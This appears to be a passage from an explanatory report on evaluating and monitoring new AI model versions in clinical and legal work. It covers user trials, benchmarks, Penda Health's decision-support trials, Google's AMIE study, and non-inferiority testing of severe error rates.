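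### Why simulated patients were a poor substitute

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so evaluators are tempted to have a language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations, using the same ten scenarios. Each time, the simulated patient received a scenario, chatted with one of the three models and then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

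The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the human results. They also varied much less than real people given the same scenario and model. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

The simulated patients' scores were inflated, and they hardly showed which scenarios would cause trouble for real people. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often on one scenario than on another, real people did so only about 3 points more often. For naming conditions, the simulated and human results were unrelated. Exam questions predicted the problems no better. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from a medical exam benchmark, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on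 the questions while its users scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario.

Simulated patients probably write more complete messages than worried people and read the whole reply. They can still expose some faults cheaply, such as a model always failing to check which other medicines a patient takes. But a good result with simulated patients doesn't show that real patients would do well. Newer models may imitate patients better, so an organisation that wants to use simulated patients should first compare their results with those of real users on some of its own cases.

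### How far the Oxford result applies to newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. A current model may ask better questions and give more consistent advice. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether people using them would too. The low scores are therefore a good reason to test version B with people, but not a reason to reject it.

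The experiment could also have made the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Participants earned £2.25 for playing a patient whose symptoms they had only read about. Someone with a real headache could answer a follow-up question from experience and would have more reason to keep asking. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, which could make them worse at describing their symptoms. The scenarios also covered common conditions that the control group might recognise without help, so a model could be more useful for a rare disease.

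### Physicians with GPT-5.4

The Oxford result might not apply to doctors, who know which symptoms matter and can judge a suggestion better than most patients. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues tested this with the NOHARM cases and a much newer model. They recruited 101 practising US generalist physicians from fields such as internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases, they could search the internet and consult medical references but not use AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4. For the remaining two, they could use any resource, including commercial AI tools for clinicians.

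The researchers scored the resulting 606 plans with the same rubrics and automated grader they used for models' answers. Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. The gains were modest, and physicians who used AI scored below leading models working alone.

Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the GPT-5.4 assistant any messages. Those 72 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and physicians who sent more didn't score higher. The physicians left many of the assistant's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Adding every recommendation it gave them would have raised their plans' scores above that of the assistant's own advice in those chats, because the plans and the advice each included useful steps that the other lacked.

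The gap between physicians who used AI and those who didn't was larger than the gap between the assigned conditions. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the larger gap as the effect of AI, because more skilled physicians may have been more likely to use it, or physicians may have used it for certain kinds of cases. The comparison between assigned conditions avoids this problem.

The grader may have counted some steps as omissions when the physicians had only implied them, since a busy doctor may not spell out routine counselling. The researchers had asked both physicians and models for comprehensive plans, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't change the habits of someone used to writing short notes. The hypothetical result also doesn't mean that doctors should accept everything a model suggests, because then nobody would catch its severe errors of commission.

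Physicians have had trouble using good advice from AI in other tests too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, although the AI alone did better than either group. If version B gives better advice than version A, but in longer answers that make the critical step harder to find, physicians may produce worse plans with B.

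### Randomised trials with law students

In law, early trials found that AI mainly saved time. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. The trial had 59 students, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

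Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools with 127 students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. The tools were OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal product that searches a database of legal sources before answering. Each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI. The tasks were a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, a persuasive letter about a covenant not to compete, and an analysis of a complaint. Graders scored the work without knowing which tool the student had used.

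According to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), which reported on the first version of the paper, o1-preview improved overall quality by about 10% to 28% on four of the six tasks. Vincent's improvements ranged from 8% to 15%. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only task that didn't involve a dispute. On five tasks, the students finished 12% to 28% faster with o1-preview and 14% to 37% faster with Vincent.

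The tools mainly improved clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks. Accuracy hardly changed, except on the complaint, where the students had to analyse a single document and were more accurate with o1-preview. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that Vincent made the work less accurate on one task. A law firm that looked only at the overall quality scores might wrongly conclude that the tools had made its advice more reliable.

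The graders also counted invented material, such as cases that don't exist. They found 11 instances in work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent and 4 without AI. Each condition covered about 254 pieces of work, and the counts are too small to establish a difference. If the true rates with o1-preview and without AI were equal, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. Vincent's low count is encouraging, but a tool that doubled the students' rate of inventions could also have produced a count that low by chance.

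After the experiment, the students thought that o1-preview had helped more with speed and Vincent more with quality. The measured results were roughly the reverse, so asking nurses or junior lawyers which version helped them most can't replace scoring their work.

### Later work without AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial that tested whether using AI for one task affects a person's reasoning on the next. The researchers recruited about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota. The students first had up to 75 minutes to write a memo explaining a legal rule from five sources. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then, without AI, all the students answered comprehension questions and wrote a second memo applying the rule to new facts. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second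 memo with Gemini.

Students who used Gemini for the first memo worked faster, and their memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They did no worse on the comprehension questions, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. They also wrote better second memos, even though they had no AI for those.

This is good evidence that using AI once doesn't immediately make people worse at reasoning. It is weaker evidence that AI improves their reasoning, because the students could consult their first memo while writing the second, as Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* explains. Those who had used Gemini therefore had better notes to work from.

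Weak memos tended to improve in the revision, while strong ones tended to get worse. Gemini may have replaced careful analysis in the strong memos with something more ordinary. But because grading is never perfectly consistent, a memo that got a high mark partly by luck will tend to get a lower one the next time, with or without AI. Everyone revised with Gemini, so there was no comparison group to separate the two explanations. An organisation testing B as an editor should have some participants revise without it.

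### How the tool presents its help

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, a randomised trial published in 2026, participants using a purpose-built assistant reviewed default judgments in debt-collection cases faster and more accurately. A default judgment is what the company owner risks by not responding to the summons. The researchers believe this may be the first study of people using AI for a legal task to show meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy.

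Their assistant highlights passages and cites its sources. They describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of help. AI highlighting reduced the time taken by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights may work better because they lead readers to the original text, where readers can check the point. An organisation should therefore test B in the software its staff will use, since the same model could produce different results in another interface.

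### Lawyers as a benchmark for legal AI products

The benchmarking company Vals AI compares legal AI products with lawyers who work without AI. Its first report, from February 2025, covered seven tasks, and large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. The lawyers thought they were working for an ordinary client and didn't know they were part of a study. A language model scored most of the work against lists of required elements.

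| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Marking up contracts | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Researching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

The products' best scores didn't rule out serious omissions. When Vals AI asked for all the text about warranty disclaimers in a document, every product found at least one of the three relevant clauses, but none found all three. A lawyer who read only the product's answer could give the client incomplete advice.

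In October 2025, Vals AI published *VLAIR*, a study of legal research in which four AI products and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions about US law. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40%, and whether the answer was ready to send to a colleague or client for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers who took part scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products averaged 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025).

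Although the products did better on average, the lawyers had fewer answers that scored zero. The lawyers' answers were shorter and more often earned partial credit. Technical faults explain some of the products' zeros, since two products between them returned nothing for seven questions. A firm should count blank answers separately from wrong ones, because it would notice a blank answer immediately.

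The vendors could withdraw their products before publication, so the published results probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs. LexisNexis withdrew from the tasks in the first report, and *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025) notes that the market leaders were missing from the second. Mondaq's *Human vs machine vs legal machine* adds that most of the research questions seemed to have a single, direct answer and that nobody could ask follow-up questions to refine an answer.

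More importantly for a firm choosing between A and B, neither report tested lawyers using the products. The lawyers' scores are a useful standard for judging a product's work, but they don't show how many of its mistakes a lawyer would catch. Lawyers do miss some mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* reports that by July 2026 a public database listed more than 2,293 incidents of AI-invented material in legal cases. This isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers prepared with AI over the same period.

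Someone without a lawyer also needs to know where to get help. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that 23 models tested by Vals AI on civil legal problems met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services. Even with an excellent explanation of the 21-day deadline, the company owner could spend the remaining six days looking for a lawyer.

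### Low stakes, few cases and short exposure

Participants in these tests know that nobody will be hurt, so a nurse may check a test reply less carefully than one that a real patient will read. Or the nurse may check it more carefully because an evaluator is watching. If half of the cases contain a hazard, nurses will soon expect one and catch more errors than they would in a normal week. Mixing the hazardous cases with many routine ones makes the test more realistic but takes more of the nurses' time.

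The number of cases matters as well as the number of participants. Bean and colleagues collected 2,400 responses, but all of them concerned the same ten scenarios. Another thousand participants would have made the results for those scenarios more precise, but would not have shown how people handle other scenarios. Every task in the Minnesota trial concerned the same unfamiliar topic, restrictions attached to personal property. An organisation with a limited budget will usually learn more by adding cases than by adding participants.

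Studies with people also take so long that the model is often out of date when the results appear. The Oxford results came out in February 2026, about 16 months after the last participant finished. An organisation can get results faster by reusing its instructions and scoring rules in a small test of each new version. It will need new cases for returning participants, who may remember the old answers.

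Most of these tests give people at most a few hours with the model. With more practice, people might learn to ask better questions, but they might also check the answers less. Wu and colleagues warn that a model's high accuracy can make people more likely to accept its errors. For example, a nurse who has seen 200 good drafts from B may only skim the next one.

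## Trials and monitoring in real practice

An organisation has to watch B in everyday work to find out whether nurses start skimming its drafts and whether that harms patients. It can limit the risk by hiding B's answers from everyone at first and giving the answers more influence only as evidence accumulates.

### From silent running to a randomised trial

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the model answers real questions as they arrive, and the software stores the answers without showing them to staff or patients. The clinic's nurses could keep using A while B silently drafts replies to the same messages.

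A clinic that receives 100 messages a day would have 5,000 pairs of drafts after 50 days. Reviewers could expect to find about 28 severe errors in A's drafts and 42 in B's, based on the error rates worked out earlier for a setting where 2% of questions contain a hazard.

| Stage | What happens | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model answers real questions, but nobody sees the answers in time to act on them | Errors on the real mix of cases, software faults | How staff and patients react |
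| Supervised use | Staff or patients see the answers while a professional checks them | Ignored warnings, slow replies, extra work, common errors | Rare harms, and what would happen without the checks |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who works with the model | Effects on errors, costs and health | Effects too small, rare or slow for the trial |
| Monitoring after approval | Staff keep recording errors and corrections | Gradual changes, faults after an update | The cause of a change, if there is no comparison group |

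### How Penda Health introduced its tool

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, see most patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes for mistakes.

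The tool's first version, from February 2024, commented only when a clinician asked. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, of which 99 had enough documentation to judge. The team rated 85 of the tool's comments good, 14 neutral and none harmful. But in a sample this small, the true rate of harmful comments could still have been about 3%. In a network with over 1,000 visits a day, that could mean 30 harmful comments daily if clinicians used the tool every time. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

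The second version used OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran in the background. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and, for a serious one, a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. From January to April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics and ran it silently for the other half.

Comparison with the silent group made it clear that clinicians who could see the alerts were at first hardly acting on them, since 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the comments often arrived too late. Engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds, and managers coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved alert then fell to 20% in the group with access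 and stayed at 40% in the silent group. However, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved were getting worse again by the end.

Silent running also raises an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the silent group. The tool had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination, but the clinician couldn't see them. Penda's reviewers concluded that visible alerts might have prevented the lapse. An infant in the group with access also died, early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably. An organisation that runs B silently should have someone promptly read any draft in which B recommends emergency care and A doesn't.

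### Fewer errors on physician review

108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits had a diagnostic error with the tool, compared with 34% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

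The physicians judged only the notes, so part of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. The tool prompted clinicians to add missing details, and by the end their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 without the tool. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would look worse than one who recorded it. Agreement between physicians was low, with a kappa of 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors. Random disagreement would tend to obscure a real difference rather than create a false one, but a shared preference for fuller notes could exaggerate the difference.

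Model graders found a larger effect than the physicians did. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had already checked the notes in the tool group, which could have led another language model to rate them more favorably.

Of the 57 clinicians with the tool, 36 answered a survey. All 36 said that the tool had improved the quality of care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial, though one respondent wrote that it "also can mislead". Clinicians who disliked the tool may have been less likely to respond.

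Patients' own reports were less clear. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Among those who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A clinic that judged its care by how many patients stayed might reward unnecessary prescriptions.

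OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. This was a good reason to run a separate trial whose outcome didn't depend on the quality of the notes.

### The randomised trial of 2026

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), then enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the tool would also apply that knowledge to the next patient. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis.

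The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and having an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who didn't know which group each officer was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged each reported event.

The physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

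Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### Why the raw and adjusted figures differ

The raw counts show slightly more failures with the tool, while the adjusted odds suggest fewer. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but a likely reason is that the share of patients seen with the tool differed between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where officers with the tool saw more of the patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

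An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 78 of 3,000 fail (2.6%) | 33 of 1,000 fail (3.3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 fail (1.0%) | 39 of 3,000 fail (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 88 of 4,000 fail (2.2%) | 72 of 4,000 fail (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. Adjusting for the clinic removes this distortion. Adjusting for the officer also helps, since one officer with many difficult patients could otherwise shift the totals.

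The trial article doesn't give the number of failures by clinic and group, so this explanation is an inference. The adjusted figure is still the better estimate because it accounts for the uneven numbers, but it isn't precise enough to establish a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds, whereas in the raw counts there were eight more failures with the tool.

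### Why the trial doesn't rule out a benefit

The confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but it extends much further towards benefit than harm. The estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If the true figure were five, Penda could avoid about 2,000 failures in its 400,000 visits a year. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, so each avoided failure would cost about $8 in model fees.

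The trial was too small to confirm an effect of this size. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers could pass on what they had learned from the tool to others in the same clinic. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so any control-group officers who had used the tool then may have kept some of the better habits. The trial lost 61 patients to follow-up in the group with the tool and 29 in the group without it. With only 196 failures in total, the missing patients could have shifted the result in either direction.

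The trial also does not prove that the tool is as safe as ordinary care. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital, and none of the serious events appeared to be due to the tool. Those numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm, and the researchers did not set in advance how much extra harm would be acceptable.

### Approval, expert ratings and patient outcomes

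The two studies produced quite different answers depending on what the researchers measured.

| Measure | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | All 36 clinicians surveyed said care had improved | Patients equally satisfied in both groups |
| Expert ratings of care | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | About 1.7 times the odds of a better rating |
| What happened to patients | No clear difference in how many felt better | No clear difference in treatment failure |

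Penda could have concluded that the tool was a great success from the clinicians' survey alone, or that it wasn't worth the effort from patient satisfaction alone. Expert ratings measure the quality of care more directly, but better care doesn't always change patients' outcomes. Most people who see a clinical officer for a cold will recover anyway, and a good treatment plan fails if the patient can't afford the medicine.

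The ratings may also overstate how much the care improved. Among patients with a fever, officers with the tool made the right decision about antibiotics in 42% of cases, compared with 46% for officers without it, a difference that chance could explain. The comparison covered only 315 patients, so it could have missed a modest improvement. In a later analysis of all the patients, antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, a saving greater than the cost of running the model.

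### A review of 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed the advice that came with 1,000 red alerts.

| The panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 716 cases. Unused good advice was therefore much more common than bad advice. Some officers may have had reasons that the panel couldn't see in the notes, such as a drug being out of stock. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

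Reviewers can't find the tool's missed alerts by checking only the ones it raised. The 2025 study gives some idea of how often the tool misses an error. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. A clinic monitoring B should therefore have experts read some unflagged answers, as it would with a model grader.

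### A supervised test of Google's AMIE

AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, talks to patients directly, so a mistake can reach them before a clinician sees it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it at a primary-care practice in Boston (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript.

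A physician watched every chat live and could stop it for any of four reasons, including possible clinical harm or serious distress. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers paused after the first ten patients to check that the supervision worked.

The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but by the same reasoning as in Penda's audit, the true rate of chats that needed stopping could still be about 3%. They spoke up three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the study's later version in *The Lancet* reports one hallucination and five chats in which clinical information was added. A doctor also rated one chat "somewhat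 harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

Ninety-eight patients also went to their appointment. Eight weeks later, the researchers established the final diagnosis from each patient's records. AMIE's list had included it in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' doctors, although the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

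These comparisons weren't fully independent, because many of the doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before the appointment. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment without a confirming test. If AMIE's suggestion influenced that judgment, the researchers would have counted AMIE as correct partly because the doctor had agreed with it. AMIE did tend to score higher for those patients, but they may have had simpler conditions.

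The researchers also switched models during the study, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the main results combine both versions. Even with no stops in 50 chats, the true stop rate for either version alone could be as high as about 6%.

The study shows that AMIE can work in a clinic under close supervision. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care. The patients were also easier to serve than the general public, because the researchers excluded emergencies, pregnancy, mental-health complaints and people without a computer. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe AMIE would be with less supervision.

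### What a law firm can monitor

A law firm would struggle to run a trial like Penda's because cases can take years and their results are a poor measure of the quality of the work. The firm can instead monitor errors that appear sooner.

Citation checks are the easiest place to start. A program can check whether each cited case exists, and a lawyer can check whether it supports the argument and is still good law. A law firm should record the mistakes in the model's first draft before anyone corrects them, because the corrections could hide a decline in the model's work. The firm can also check the other side's briefs for important precedents that the model's memo left out, and should record each one as an omission.

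Corrections by supervising lawyers cover more kinds of error, including missed deadlines. But a fall in corrections can mean that the drafts have improved or that the lawyers are checking them less carefully. To tell the difference, a second lawyer can recheck a sample of approved work. Suppose supervisors correct severe errors in 12 of 100 memos written with version A and 6 of 100 written with version B. If a second lawyer rechecks all the remaining memos and finds severe errors in 2 more of A's and 8 more of B's, both versions produced 14 faulty memos, but B's errors were harder to spot.

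Court sanctions are the most public sign of AI errors in legal work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had fabricated and then stood by them. The total in the public database of AI-fabricated material is harder to interpret, because not every incident leads to a sanction, and the total can rise because more lawyers use AI or because courts get better at detecting fabrications.

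For a single firm, sanctions come too rarely and too late to compare two versions. Suppose one filing in 200 contains an invented case and courts sanction one in ten of those. A firm that makes 500 filings a year would expect one sanction every four years, and by then it would probably have replaced the model several times. Sanctions for invented cases also don't reveal most omissions. If B fails to mention the company owner's 21-day deadline, the company may lose by default without any court learning that a model was involved. A firm should investigate even a single sanction, but a clean record is only weak evidence that B is safe.

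## Deciding whether a new version may replace the old

Someone who has to approve or reject version B this month can't wait for court sanctions or patients' outcomes. That person will usually have expert reviews of both versions' answers, a preference score and perhaps a small test with staff. In the invented case, judges preferred B in 63% of comparisons, but experts found severe errors in 20 of B's answers and 10 of A's.

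### Comparing the versions case by case

Both versions answered the same 1,000 cases, so the experts can sort the cases by which version failed.

| | B makes no severe error | B makes a severe error |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no severe error | 974 | 16 |
| A makes a severe error | 6 | 4 |

Only the 22 cases in which one version failed and the other didn't can separate them. The difference is (16 − 6) / 1,000, or 1.0 percentage point, and its margin of error is

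1.96 × √(22 − 10² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.9 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. If A and B had answered two different sets of 1,000 cases, the same totals would give a wider interval, from −0.1 to 2.1, because one set might have been harder. Using the same cases also prevents simple mistakes, such as comparing B's answers from July with A's from January, when the difference would partly reflect seasonal changes in illness.

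The interval only just excludes zero, and the formula is approximate for counts this small. If the two versions were equally likely to be the one that failed, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would occur about 5% of the time. The evidence that B is worse is fairly strong but not conclusive.

### Putting the burden of proof on the new version

The organisation can reject B without proof that it is worse. If it required such proof, it would approve the most new versions after the smallest and sloppiest tests, because those tests rarely detect any difference.

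*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test as starting from the opposite assumption, that the new model is worse than the old by an unacceptable amount. The new model passes only if the data refute this. Suppose the organisation has set a margin of 0.5 percentage points, or five additional severe errors per 1,000 cases. B passes only if its whole interval lies below 0.5. The interval reaches 1.9, so B doesn't pass, despite its 63% win rate, and A stays in use. The test hasn't shown that B exceeds the margin either, because the interval also includes values below 0.5.

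B's developer could fairly object that the test was too small. Even if the 22 cases had split 11 to 11, the interval would have reached 0.9 and B would have failed. An equally safe version would need a test of about 6,900 cases to have an 80% chance of passing. The organisation should calculate this before the test, or it may pay for an evaluation that a good version would usually fail. But B's observed difference is already twice the margin, so the size of the test isn't its only problem.

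The developer could also object that the test set has a larger share of hazardous cases than everyday work does. Suppose that 12 of the 16 cases in which only B failed were hazardous, as were 3 of the 6 in which only A failed. If hazards occur in 2% of real questions, weighting the results to match reduces the difference to about 0.3 points. The interval runs from −0.3 to 0.9, and B still fails. In the 100 hazardous cases, B's rate of severe errors is 9 points higher than A's, with an interval from about 2 to 16.

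### A separate limit for severe errors

If the organisation had relied on an overall score, it could easily have approved B. Suppose it averages each version's win rate with its percentage of answers that contain no severe error. A scores (37 + 99) / 2 = 68, and B scores (63 + 98) / 2 = 80.5. B would stay ahead as long as it made severe errors in fewer than 270 of the 1,000 cases. Giving severe errors more weight would lower that number, but pleasant answers could still make up for dangerous ones in the score.

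The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, judges gains and losses in performance separately. In a hypothetical example from its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer retrains software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, in order to reduce false alarms. To release the new version, the manufacturer must show both that false alarms have fallen significantly and that the software's ability to detect instability is within a non-inferiority margin of the original's.

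The organisation can treat B the same way, counting its win rate in its favour only after B passes the test on severe errors.

### Setting the limits before seeing the results

Someone who has seen the interval from 0.1 to 1.9 could choose a margin of 2.0, and B would pass. They could also decide that several of B's severe errors were really moderate, or keep adding cases until the interval was favourable. A person could do any of this in good faith, because there is usually a plausible argument for each change.

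Before testing, the organisation should therefore write down the cases, the definition of a severe error, the reviewing procedure, the margin and the consequences of failure. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to commit to recording a failure and not releasing a change that misses its criteria. They may test again if they trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A hospital could allow a similar exception, for example if its testing software dropped part of a conversation, provided it reruns the test on both versions.

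The margin is easier to set when it is converted into a number of patients affected. For a clinic that drafts 5,000 replies a year, a margin of 0.5 percentage points allows up to 25 additional severe errors in the drafts. If nurses catch 70% of them, up to seven or eight reach patients. The clinic's managers should decide whether B's benefits could justify those errors, and they may well choose a smaller margin.

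Even a sensible margin can permit a slow decline. If each new version's severe error rate may be up to 0.5 percentage points higher than the last, a model that starts with 10 severe errors per 1,000 cases could have nearly 30 after four replacements that all passed. The FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original device and the last modified version, which would catch this decline. An absolute limit, such as 10 severe errors per 1,000 cases, is a further safeguard.

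### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a later version C makes no severe errors at all in 300 cases. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of such a result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean result would be even less likely at any higher rate, so the evaluator can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. The 3/n limit used earlier to set the size of a test, which statisticians call the rule of three, comes from the same reasoning. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

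A clinic that sends 5,000 replies a year could therefore approve C after 300 perfect answers and still get almost 50 severe errors in the first year's drafts. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble the clinic's real questions and that reviewers notice every error. If reviewers notice only 60% of severe errors, 300 clean reviews rule out only rates above about 1.7%.

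Scoring 3,000 answers with a rubric would take one reviewer about 237 hours at the median speed of the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study. If three reviewers each scored every answer, it would take about 710 hours in total. Many organisations can't spend that much reviewer time on every new version.

### When the organisation can't afford enough reviews

Experts can concentrate on the types of case where an error does the most damage. If the new version makes no severe errors in 300 hazardous cases, its severe error rate in such cases is probably below 1%. If 2% of real questions are hazardous, severe errors in those cases would then affect at most about one question in 5,000 overall. This test doesn't cover the routine 98% of questions or any hazards that nobody thought to include.

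A model grader can help with the rest if the organisation has measured how many of C's severe errors the grader misses. Suppose experts plant severe errors in 30 of C's answers and the grader catches all of them. By the rule of three, it probably misses no more than 10% of such errors. If the grader then flags 300 of 3,000 new answers and experts find no severe errors in those 300, C's true rate of severe errors is probably below roughly 0.1%, and the experts have read only a tenth of the answers. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so experts should also read a sample of the answers that the grader passed.

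The organisation can also restrict the model to the uses it has tested. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), all six models answered clinical questions competently in English, but the smaller models' results did not carry over to Hausa, a West African language. The researchers conclude that nobody should rely on a model below the frontier tier for clinical guidance in a language it hasn't been evaluated in. The study was small, with 128 responses, and its two Hausa-speaking scorers had no clinical qualifications. Its recommendation is still sensible for a clinic that has tested B only in English or only on adults.

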